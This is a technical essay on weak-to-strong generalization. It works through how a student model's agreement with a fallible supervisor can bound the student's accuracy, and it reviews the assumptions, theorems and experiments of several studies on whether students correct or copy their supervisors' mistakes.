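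When the student corrects exactly half of the supervisor's errors, the number of corrections equals the number of shared errors, so the agreement score equals the student's accuracy. This is why the two limits meet at 1 − d. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), which estimates accuracy from agreement among models, gives an example with four items. Two classifiers are each wrong on two items, with one error in common. They agree on two of the four items, so the agreement score of 50% matches the accuracy of the classifier being assessed, even though the reference classifier is also right only half the time. Anyone who reports a student's agreement score as an estimate of its accuracy is in effect assuming that the student corrects half of the supervisor's errors.

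Xu and colleagues call their assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. A student that guesses on yes/no items is right on half of the supervisor's errors. But a more accurate student may not satisfy the assumption. A perfect copy of a supervisor that is 80% accurate is far more accurate than a guesser, yet it corrects none of the supervisor's errors. So the assumption is mild for a model that reached its answers independently, but demanding for one that learned from the reference labels.

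However, it is compatible with positive dependence. In an example from the paper's appendix, one annotator is right on 70% of yes/no items. A second annotator is right on 80% of the items the first gets right and 60% of those the first gets wrong. Their errors tend to coincide, but the second annotator still corrects most of the first one's mistakes. The second is right on 74% of items overall and agrees with the first on 68%. The lower limit of 68% is correct, but it is below the first annotator's 70% accuracy and so can't show that the second is better. The method can therefore miss a real improvement.

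With three or more labels, the limit s ≥ 1 − d still holds, and its condition is easier to meet. The proof requires only that, when the supervisor is wrong, the student gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the supervisor's label. On a chess puzzle, a student that avoids the supervisor's bad move may choose a different bad move, which doesn't affect the condition.

### Certifying a model against human annotators

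All of this takes the supervisor's accuracy as known. Xu and colleagues instead use their ceiling on the average accuracy of human annotators. Since they assume that the annotators' correct answers are positively dependent, annotators i and j, with accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, are both right on at least a share aᵢaⱼ of items. Whenever both are right, they give the same label. Hence

aᵢaⱼ ≤ P(both right) ≤ P(same label)

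Averaging over all pairs of annotators gives the square of their average accuracy on the left and their average rate of agreement on the right. The ceiling on average accuracy is therefore

U = √(average pairwise agreement)

If annotators agree with each other on 81% of items on average, their average accuracy is at most about 90%. Shared mistakes also count as agreement, so they raise this upper bound and make the certificate harder to obtain.

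The proof includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With three annotators, these self-pairs make up three of the nine pairs and raise the ceiling noticeably, so Xu and colleagues also calculate a lower version without them. The two versions converge as the number of annotators grows, but with few annotators the lower one is only an approximation. If there are two annotators, one always right and the other right half the time on yes/no items, they agree on half the items. The approximate ceiling is then √0.5, or 70.7%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%. The proven ceiling is 86.6%.

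To certify a model, Xu and colleagues combine the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model agrees with the result. Under their other assumption, this agreement rate is a floor on the model's accuracy. If the floor is above the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

They applied the method to published results on two collections of human-labeled text. Labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has two-label and five-label versions, indicate how positive or negative a passage is. Labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) indicate whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

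| Benchmark | Labels | Test items | Annotators per item | Approximate ceiling | Proven ceiling | Highest model floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two labels | 2 | 1,821 | 3 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| SST, five labels | 5 | 2,210 | 3 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| SNLI | 3 | 10,000 | 5 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The best models, StructBERT on two-label SST and SemBERT on SNLI, beat both ceilings. BERT on two-label SST and an early pretrained transformer on SNLI beat only the approximate one. No model came close to either ceiling on five-label SST, where the annotators often disagreed with each other and with the models.

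These figures come from finite samples, so Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score. They raise the ceiling and lower the floor until the two meet, and then bound the probability that sampling error was larger than either adjustment. With N items and adjustments of t₁ to the average agreement behind the ceiling and t₂ to the floor, the score is

1 − exp(−2N t₁²) − exp(−2N t₂²)

Choosing the adjustments to maximize the score gave 99.99% for SemBERT but only 62% for StructBERT, which had a much smaller test set. For BERT the score was below zero, so there was no guarantee.

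These scores use the approximate ceiling. Recalculating SemBERT's score with the proven ceiling, using the rounded figures in the table, gives only about 70%. The near-certainty of the published score therefore depends on an approximation that is not guaranteed to hold with five annotators. The score also accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

The researchers could check those assumptions only on two artificial tasks. For each task, they generated 100 images, each with 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and asked ten online workers to name the most common colour or the most common shape. They knew the correct answers because a program had drawn the images.

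The assumption about annotators held on both tasks. On colours, annotators were right on 83.6% of images overall and on 85.0% of the images that another annotator got right. On shapes, which were harder, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%.

To check the assumption about models, they trained a stronger image model on 512 examples and a weaker one on 128. When the workers' combined answer about colours was wrong, both models were always right. When the combined answer about shapes was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages match 17 and 11 images out of 19, so there may be little evidence that the weaker model satisfies the assumption. A model that was right only half the time would get at least 11 out of 19 about a third of the time. With five possible shapes, though, a model can satisfy the assumption while being right less than half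 the time.

The bounds also behaved as the theory predicts. Every model's floor was below its true accuracy and tended to rise towards it as more workers' answers were combined into the label. The stronger model's floor exceeded both ceilings with more than four workers on colours and more than six on shapes.

However, the models in this check learned to detect and count objects in generated images, apparently without using the workers' answers, so they had no opportunity to pick up the workers' mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about students trained on fallible labels, for which the assumption is most doubtful. There is no answer key for SST or SNLI, so nobody could check either assumption there. The paper also notes that the assumptions might fail if annotators collude.

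Even a valid certificate compares the model with the average annotator, which may not be its supervisor. Benchmark models usually learn from combined labels, which can be much more accurate than one person's. If three annotators are each right on 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 89.6%. A student trained on that vote and right on 85% of items would be more accurate than the average annotator but less accurate than the vote. Showing that the student is better than the vote would require its agreement with the vote to exceed the vote's own accuracy, which can be higher than the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy.

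### Comparing the assumptions

The table shows what follows from each assumption when the supervisor is 80% accurate and the items are yes/no. The last column gives the disagreement rates compatible with each assumption. The two disagreement rates in the middle columns are only ten points apart, but no assumption guarantees that the student is more accurate than the supervisor at both rates.

| Assumption | Student accuracy if d = 15% | Student accuracy if d = 25% | Possible disagreement rates |
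|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% to 95%: undecided | 55% to 95%: undecided | 0% to 100% |
| Nested errors | 95%: better | contradicted | 0% to 20% |
| Independent errors | contradicted | 91.7%: better | 20% to 80% |
| Positive dependence | 65% to 95%: undecided | 55% to 91.7%: undecided | 0% to 80% |
| κ = 0.4 | 91.7%: better | 63.9%: worse | 14.1% to 30% |
| κ = 0.5 | 83.3%: better | contradicted | 12.3% to 22.9% |
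| κ = 0.6 | 70.8%: worse | contradicted | 10.3% to 16.8% |
| Student repeats at least half of the supervisor's errors | 65% to 85%: undecided | 55% to 75%: worse | 0% to 90% |
| Student corrects at least half of the supervisor's errors | 85% to 95%: better | 75% to 95%: undecided | 10% to 100% |

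## Can the way the student was trained supply the missing assumption?

Every assumption so far has been about which items the student and the supervisor get wrong, which nobody can observe without true labels. But developers know how they trained the student. If some kind of training always moves a student from its supervisor's labels towards the truth, then disagreement is evidence of improvement, and we no longer have to guess how the errors overlap.

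Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for students that predict numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule or the mark for an essay. A model's error is then the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's is the misfit. It plays the part of the disagreement rate, and measuring it takes no true labels. Under certain conditions on the training,

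student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

so a larger misfit guarantees a larger improvement.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05. The square roots of the three quantities always obey the triangle inequality. The roots of 0.20 and 0.05 are 0.447 and 0.224, so the root of the student's error is between 0.224 and 0.671, and the error itself is between 0.05 and 0.45. The student could therefore be much better or much worse than its supervisor. The theorem lowers the upper bound from 0.45 to 0.15, which proves that the student is better.

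### Why the closest fit has to be an improvement

The theorem has three conditions, none of which restricts the supervisor. The set of functions available to the student must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set must also contain the truth, and the student must be the function in the set with the smallest misfit.

Developers often leave a pretrained model's internal features fixed and train only a final linear layer. The student can then be any weighted sum of those features, and the set of all such sums is convex.

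For the proof, picture the supervisor's predictions W, the student's predictions S and the true values T as three points. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their values. Since the set is convex and contains both S and T, it contains the whole line segment between them. If we move from S a small fraction λ of the way towards T, the squared distance to W becomes

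|W − S|² − 2λ (W − S)·(T − S) + λ² |T − S|²

where the dot stands for the average product of the two differences. If that product were positive, a small enough step would bring us closer to W. But S is already the closest point in the set, so the product must be zero or negative. Geometrically, the angle at S is a right angle or obtuse. Therefore

|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |T − S|² − 2 (W − S)·(T − S) ≥ |W − S|² + |T − S|²

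The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side is the misfit plus the student's error.

If the set consists of all weighted sums of fixed features, the student could also move directly away from T without leaving the set, so the product must be exactly zero. The student's error then equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. In the example, the two known numbers determine that the student's error is exactly 0.15.

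A three-item example shows how much depends on the truth being in the set. A student that can fit only straight lines learns from a supervisor that labels three evenly spaced items 5, 2 and 11. The closest line is 3, 6, 9, with a misfit of (4 + 16 + 4)/3 = 8.

| Item | Supervisor | Student | Truth, if a straight line | Truth, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
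| 3 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 14 |
| Supervisor's error | | | 9 | 9 |
| Student's error | | | 1 | 33 |

The supervisor is off by 3 on every item in both cases. If the truth is a straight line, the student's squared error is 9 − 8 = 1, as the theorem requires. If it isn't, the student can be far less accurate than its supervisor, even though the supervisor's error and the misfit are the same.

The theorem is closely related to the nested-errors assumption. If we code yes/no labels as 1 and 0, the squared error becomes the error rate and the misfit becomes the disagreement rate d. The inequality would then be s ≥ a + d, which means that every disagreement corrects a supervisor error. However, functions that output only 0 or 1 do not form a convex set, because the average of 0 and 1 is one half. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to students that give yes/no answers.

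### How well misfit predicted the gain

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on artificial data. They used a random neural network to generate the true features, and each task was a random weighted sum of those features. The supervisor's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer one, both pretrained on ten such tasks. For each of 100 new tasks, they trained the supervisor's final layer on 2,000 true values and the student's on 2,000 of the supervisor's predictions. The student's gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, as we would expect for weighted sums of features.

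The next experiments used three collections of molecules, with a full-sized pretrained chemistry model as the student and eight much smaller models as supervisors. The table compares the theorem's limit with the student's measured error. Each range covers the eight supervisors, with results averaged over three data splits.

| Data set | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's measured error |
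|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.24 |
| ESOL | −0.89 to 0.49 | 1.39 to 3.44 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 to 6.76 | 3.84 to 10.45 |

The student's error was above the limit in all 24 comparisons. Five of the limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the theorem's conditions cannot have held exactly. Charikar and colleagues conclude that error terms missing from the simple inequality were not negligible here. They still found that students with more misfit tended to gain more, on molecules, essay marking and French review ratings. On Lipop and ESOL, choosing the supervisor with the lowest limit also gave the best student. On FreeSolv, that choice gave a student with an error of 5.00, while another supervisor's student had an error of 3.84. Misfit seems useful for comparing students, but these results don't support using it as a guarantee.

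They also swapped the two networks, so that the eight-layer model supervised the two-layer one. The misfit then matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, instead of how much better. The same happened in the original roles when they pretrained both networks on only five tasks with 250 examples each, apparently because the larger network had learned worse features from so little data. So a developer can't tell from the models' sizes whether misfit means improvement.

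### When the student can only approximate the truth

A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues covers the case where the true function lies slightly outside the set. Let ε be the error of the best function in the set, which is the error the student would have after training on unlimited true labels. The limit on the student's error then rises by terms of order √ε and, if the student trains on n labels, by terms of order n^(−1/4). Halving the n^(−1/4) terms therefore takes 16 times as many labels.

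The √ε term can be large. If we apply the proof's steps to the running example with unlimited labels, an ε of 0.01 raises the limit from 0.15 to about 0.36, well above the supervisor's 0.20. The proof shows an improvement over the supervisor only if ε is below about 0.0008.

For students that fit weighted sums of fixed features, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula. Call the supervisor's prediction minus the student's the leftover. Then

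gain = misfit − 2 × average of (true value × leftover)

Everything here is observable except the last average, which is the counterpart of q, the student's unknown share of correct answers on the disputed items. In the three-item example, the leftovers are 2, −4 and 2. Their average product with the straight-line truth is zero, so the gain equals the misfit of 8. With the other truth, the average product is 16, so the gain is 8 − 32 = −24.

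Li and Cai also construct two situations with identical unlabeled data in which the same student has different gains, −1 and 3. Knowing the supervisor's error would distinguish these situations, since it is 3.25 in one and 11.25 in the other. But knowing it is not enough in general, because the supervisor's error is the same in both cases of the three-item example.

An outside limit on ε helps. Li and Cai's sharp range for the gain then runs from misfit − 2√(ε × misfit) to misfit + 2√(ε × misfit). The table shows this range for a supervisor with an error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05.

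| Largest ε allowed | Student's error | Proven better? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.005 | 0.118 to 0.182 | yes |
| 0.0125 | 0.10 to 0.20 | no, may be equal |
| 0.02 | 0.087 to 0.213 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 | no |

The student is guaranteed to be better than its supervisor only if ε is less than a quarter of the misfit. This is a breakdown point, like the limit of d/2 on new errors, and both are stricter for a student that stays closer to its supervisor.

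### From squared error to probabilities

Most language-model tasks call for a choice between labels, and developers usually train on them with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They use the fact that the inequality for closest points holds for a whole family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes squared distance. Another member is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probabilities of "yes", p and r, it is

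D(p‖r) = p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence of the model from the truth plus a constant that depends only on the task. The theorem becomes

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − average D(student‖supervisor)

Ordinary training minimises D(supervisor‖student), but the theorem requires the student to minimise D(student‖supervisor). This reversed divergence is infinite if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of zero and the student gives it a positive probability. The supervisor therefore has to supply probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so a list of yes/no labels from a human reviewer is not enough.

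Standard classifiers also fail the convexity requirement, because each converts a weighted sum of features into a probability with an S-shaped curve, and the average of two such curves is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by letting the student output a weighted average of k classifiers. The inequality then holds up to an error term that shrinks like 1/√k, so halving the error term takes four times as many classifiers.

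With k = 100, Mulgund and Pabbaraju used GPT-2 to supervise three larger GPT-2 models on four language tasks. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and the larger students had both more misfit and a lower loss. Image classifiers showed the same trend. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem allows only up to its error term. They attributed much of this to the students being unable to represent the truth, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they replaced the truth with the predictions of the best such student, which the students can represent by construction, the gain followed the misfit much more closely.

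The result also depends on using one fixed measure of distance. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) considers a model that minimises the largest of several Bregman divergences from its source, a cautious choice when it is unclear which one matters. The paper proves that the inequality can then fail for one of those divergences, even when the set of models is convex.

### Removing convexity

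Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do without both convexity and the condition that the student can represent the truth. They imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, with a newly trained supervisor each time. Many different supervisors could have led to the same student, and the average of their predictions is called the posterior mean teacher. Let δ be the average squared distance between the student and this teacher. For squared error, they prove that

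student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + 2√(student's error × δ)

where every term is an average over the repetitions.

The proof expands the supervisor's error as before. It then averages the product term over all the supervisors that could have produced the student and bounds its size using the lengths of the two differences, rather than using an angle to fix its sign.

How useful this inequality is depends on δ. Without further assumptions, we know only that δ is at most the misfit. If δ equals the misfit, which is 0.05 in the running example, the inequality limits the student's error to 0.45, the same as the triangle inequality does. If δ is zero, the limit is 0.15. The inequality proves that the student is better only if δ is below about 0.003, or 6% of the misfit. So the theorem holds for any student, but it proves an improvement only for one that is very close to a teacher that,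 as Xu, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, developers generally cannot compute.

They do give an example in which δ approaches zero. The supervisor is a linear model whose coefficients vary randomly with variance B. The student is a very wide network that trains on fewer labels than the supervisor has coefficients. If γ is the ratio of labels to coefficients, the misfit approaches B(1 − γ) while δ approaches zero. The student has too few labels to reproduce the supervisor's quirks, so it ends up near the average of the supervisors that fit those labels. With more labels, it copies more of the quirks, and the guaranteed gain shrinks.

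In experiments with language models, students trained on the averaged predictions of several supervisors had a lower test loss than students trained on one supervisor's predictions. That agrees with the theory, although averaging imperfect models often helps anyway. The theorem is about the average over many possible supervisors, so it could hold even if a particular student is worse than its own supervisor.

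### Students that can copy their supervisor

If the supervisor's function is in the student's set, the closest fit is that function itself, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that their theorems guarantee nothing in this case. A more capable student is more likely to be able to represent the truth, but also the supervisor's mistakes.

Such a student can still improve if training stops before it has copied everything. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse this for networks in which only the last layer learns, with a limited number of neurons in the supervisor and infinitely many in the student. They scale errors so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. The student starts by always predicting zero, and if training never stops, it ends as a copy of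 the supervisor. It learns the simple parts of the supervisor's predictions before the complicated parts, where most of the supervisor's mistakes are.

If training stops at the right time, the student can be much more accurate than its supervisor. Oliveira and Paquette show that the student's error cannot be less than the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.20 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.04. When the truth has a single level of complexity, stopping at the right time brings the student's error down to the order of this square. Their calculations rely on an approximation that matches simulations, but they have not proved it for these networks.

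Misfit does not predict the gain here, because an untrained student has a large misfit and an error of 1, while a fully trained one has no misfit and no gain. The best time to stop training depends on the truth, which may help explain why Burns and colleagues recovered more of the performance gap when they used true labels to decide when to stop. If the truth mixes simple and complicated parts, the student may need to keep training to learn the complicated part while it is already copying the supervisor's mistakes about the simple one. In one such example, the best student's error is of the order of the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of its square. If the truth includes a part that the supervisor's network could not represent, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

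### A lower loss can come with lower accuracy

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the loss, not to accuracy. Suppose the true answer to three items is "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. If a probability above one half counts as a "yes", the supervisor is right on two of the three. Suppose also that the student can only give every item the same probability. The set of such predictions is convex and contains the truth, a probability of 1 for every item. The student's closest fit to the supervisor is 0.4 for every item, so it is wrong on all three.

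The supervisor's squared error is 0.44, the misfit is 0.08 and the student's squared error is 0.36, exactly as the theorem predicts. But the student now answers "no" to everything, so its accuracy has fallen from two thirds to zero. Its squared error is lower because it is less badly wrong on the third item, but the two answers that were only just right are now wrong.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect accuracy to rise as the loss falls, and in most of their experiments accuracy did not fall. But they state that the theory does not guarantee a rise. To know whether s is above a, we would need a further assumption, for example about how far the predicted probabilities are from one half.

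### Checking the conditions without true labels

Whether the set of functions a student can learn is convex depends on the student's design, so it can be checked without data. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer that predicts numbers, but generally not when it adjusts every layer of a neural network. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex sets on artificial data and found that the gain still followed the misfit. This is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover those sets.

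Developers can also check whether a linear student is the closest fit to the supervisor. If it is, the differences between its predictions and the supervisor's average to zero when multiplied by any of its features. This check requires no labels beyond the supervisor's predictions. Students fail it if their training stopped early or penalised large weights. Li and Cai show that the formula for the gain then has an additional term that depends on the truth, and that ignoring this term can make a loss look like a gain or the reverse. For the averaged classifiers of Mulgund and Pabbaraju, the search for the closest fit can get stuck, so a developer who finds no better fit cannot be sure that none exists.

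Whether the student can represent the truth is much harder to establish. The theorem implies that the misfit cannot exceed the supervisor's error, so a larger misfit shows that at least one of the theorem's conditions fails, just as a disagreement rate above 1 − a refutes nested errors. This check would have detected a violation in the five molecular comparisons with negative limits, but not in the other 19. For a linear student, any misfit up to the supervisor's error is compatible with some truth that the student can represent, so these two numbers cannot confirm that it can represent the actual truth.

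The unverifiable assumption is therefore now about what the student's features can express, rather than which mistakes it shares with its supervisor. One advantage is that other tasks provide some evidence about this assumption. A developer can train the same final layer on true labels for a similar task and measure ε there. Using that figure for a task without an answer key assumes that the features serve both tasks equally well, and the figure must be less than a quarter of the misfit to be useful. Even a small ε would not be enough for the students that prompted the question, because Burns and colleagues generally fine-tuned whole language models to choose between labels, which takes their students outside the convex sets that these guarantees require.

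## Which assumptions do measurements on AI students support?

When a task has an answer key, researchers can count corrections and new errors instead of making assumptions about them. Burns and colleagues published such measurements in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. Goel and colleagues used newer open models in 2025, and their figures are detailed enough to test most of the assumptions described so far.

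### How often students repeat their supervisors' mistakes

Burns and colleagues drew their students and supervisors from one family of models, the largest of which used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. On the language tasks, chess puzzles and predictions of which reply people prefer, students given ordinary training agreed with their supervisors at a consistently high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

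If a student disagrees with its supervisor less often than the supervisor is wrong, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes more often than it makes new ones. This rules out independent errors if the supervisor is right more than half the time.

They also measured agreement separately on the items the supervisor got right and the items it got wrong. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This surprised the researchers, because the training rewarded every student for matching the supervisor and the larger students had more capacity to do so. They suggest that pretrained models may not easily learn another model's errors from limited fine-tuning data.

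Students can also be trained with an "auxiliary confidence loss", which rewards a student for being confident in its own answer even where the supervisor's label contradicts it. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor significantly less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, so most of the extra disagreements were corrections. But for smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

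In a few settings, the confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor to below the student's accuracy. On yes/no tasks, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, as Xu and colleagues assume in their certificate. Burns and colleagues single out these settings as the most successful, which suggests that in other settings agreement was usually above accuracy and students corrected fewer than half of the mistakes.

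The balance between corrections and copied mistakes also shifted during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferred replies often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once, because it had started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The disagreement rate probably keeps falling throughout such a run, first as the student's accuracy improves and then as it worsens.

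### Supervisors with equal accuracy and different mistakes

A supervisor's accuracy does not determine how many of its mistakes a student will copy. Burns and colleagues showed this with artificial supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for each question. Each supervisor could use only the first part of the feature list. Its student could use more of the list, so it could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly. These students were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors' labels far more often than those labels were correct.

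The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to keep the error rate the same. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. The researchers also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. That student learned the supervisor's systematic mistakes but not the random ones, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

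Independence holds when labels are flipped at random, because whether a label is flipped doesn't depend on how hard the item is for the student. The independence formula would give the right accuracy for a student compared with such labels on new items. It would fail for a student that had learned to imitate its supervisor, even if the supervisor's accuracy were the same.

In another test on several language tasks, the researchers made several sets of labels by flipping those of the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions on which a strong model was least sure, or the ones it answered most confidently and correctly. Each set had the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, but the students' results varied widely. Students learned mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as question length, much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes. Random label errors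 often did no lasting harm, but the researchers consider them very unlike the errors human supervisors would make.

### Counting corrections and new errors

Goel and colleagues paired each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 yes/no language tasks. They followed the same procedure as Burns and colleagues, which includes training a copy of each student on true labels. We call this copy the truth-trained model.

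Averaged over all 180 runs, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of test items, the students on 82.5% and the truth-trained models on 86.3%. The supervisor, the truth-trained model or both were right on 89.2%. By subtraction, the supervisor was right and the truth-trained model wrong on 2.9% of items, and the truth-trained model was right and the supervisor wrong on 10.0%. The table combines these shares with the student's average accuracy in each group.

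| Which model was right | Share of items | Student's accuracy there | Student right (share of all items) | Student wrong (share of all items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth-trained model | 76.3% | 97.2% | 74.2% | 2.1% |
| Supervisor only | 2.9% | 42.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Truth-trained model only | 10.0% | 71.9% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% | 1.3% | 9.5% |

The last two columns are approximate because they are products of averages and group sizes vary across tasks. They add up to a student accuracy of 83.9%, 1.4 points above the measured figure.

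The identity s = a + c − e holds exactly for averages, so the students' measured lead of 3.3 points must equal corrections minus new errors. If we count only the corrections in the third row, c is at least about 7.2%, so e is at least 79.2 + 7.2 − 82.5, or about 3.9%. Adding the corrections in the last row raises c to 8.5% and e to 5.2%. New errors therefore made up roughly 4% to 5% of items, and the students disagreed with their supervisors on roughly 11% to 14%.

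These students kept about 93% to 95% of their supervisors' correct answers, so their errors were not nested. The nested-errors estimate, a + d, would have put their accuracy at 90% to 93%, which is at least eight points too high and above the accuracy of the models trained on true labels. The conclusion that the errors were not nested does not depend on multiplying averages, because the students were wrong on 2.8% of items even where the supervisor and the model trained on true labels were both right.

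One could not have inferred this from the average values of a and d, because the disagreement rate was well below the supervisors' error rate of 20.8%.

The students corrected only about 35% to 41% of their supervisors' mistakes, so the assumption that a student corrects at least half seems to fail on average. To reach half, corrections would have had to make up 10.4% of items and new errors 7.1%, which is nearly twice what the table gives. Relying on the assumption would have wrongly guaranteed an accuracy of at least 86% to 89%, equal to the agreement score, for students that were 82.5% accurate. It would still have led to the correct conclusion that the students were more accurate than their supervisors.

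The students' and supervisors' errors were also far from independent. The students were right on 93% to 95% of the items their supervisors got right, but on at most about 41% of those their supervisors got wrong.

New errors made up about 35% to 38% of the disagreements, which is why the students were more accurate than their supervisors. If the same proportion held in the running example, where the supervisor is 80% accurate and the disagreement rate is 15%, the student would be about 84% accurate.

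### How far these averages can be trusted

The pattern was similar for all 12 pairs. The student's accuracy ranged from 68% to 77% where only the truth-trained model was right, and from 35% to 50% where only the supervisor was right. These are averages over 15 tasks, so a student could still have corrected more than half of its supervisor's mistakes on some of them.

Some of the corrections and new errors were probably due to chance. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the true labels changed about one prediction in ten. They think this variation could explain much of the 12.2% accuracy on items that both other models got wrong. Chance may also explain some of the new errors on items that both other models got right. These errors were more than half of all new errors, by the estimate in the table.

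Two choices in the experiment may have made the students look better than usual. The researchers trained them with the confidence loss, which reduced the copying of mistakes in the earlier experiments. They also dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that, on some tasks, training on those supervisors' labels made the student less accurate than before. Such a student can still be more accurate than its supervisor, so the omission doesn't necessarily hide cases in which the student was worse. But it does exclude the largest gaps in capability between supervisor and student, which matter most for supervising very advanced models.

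The averages come from items that the students had not trained on. Students copied the supervisor more on the training items. When only the supervisor was right, students were right on 59% of training items, compared with 42% of new items. When only the truth-trained model was right, they were right on 56% of training items, compared with 72% of new items. A developer who measured the disagreement rate on the student's training data would therefore measure a different mixture of corrections and new errors than on new items.

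Goel and colleagues used their version of error consistency to compare each supervisor with its student before the student learned from it. Students gained more on tasks where the two models were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the apparent effect may be due to students having more room to improve on some tasks than on others. Gain here means the student's improvement over its own starting accuracy, not its lead over the supervisor.

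They also noticed that similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. This makes it hard to borrow a value of κ, the measure of error overlap, for a task without an answer key. A value from other models on the same task might be close, but measuring it requires true labels for that task. A value from another task could be far off. In the averages above, κ is between 0.56 and 0.64, and an increase of only 0.02 to 0.03 would have meant that the students were no better than their supervisors.

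### Overlap between models trained separately

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from models that did not learn from each other's labels. It can show how much models' errors overlap before weak-to-strong training, but not how that training changes the overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 four-option questions, pairs from a group of 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

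These figures are useful for tasks with three or more labels, where differing errors complicate every formula. If two models are both wrong on 10% of items, they would give different wrong answers on about 4% of all items at the first rate and about 6% at the second. A student that has learned from its supervisor's labels probably repeats its supervisor's wrong answers more often, which would make differing errors rarer. The experiments by Goel and colleagues cannot test this because all their items were yes/no.

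Two studies found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The overlap in mistakes rose with accuracy, even after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures.

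This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes, because the studies made different comparisons. Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and made the student larger, so the gap between them grew. In the studies of separately trained models, errors overlapped most when both models were accurate. If developers use ever better AI models to supervise ever better students, errors may overlap more over time. If the supervisors are people, whose abilities stay roughly the same, the result from Burns and colleagues is the closer parallel.

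Training on a supervisor's labels can change whether agreement overstates or understates a student's accuracy. Kim and colleagues scored models against the answers of another model, the judge. The scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A weak-to-strong student is stronger than its supervisor, so its agreement score should be too low, but in the experiments by Goel and colleagues it was too high. The two studies used different benchmarks, but the most likely reason is that the students had learned some of their supervisors' mistakes.

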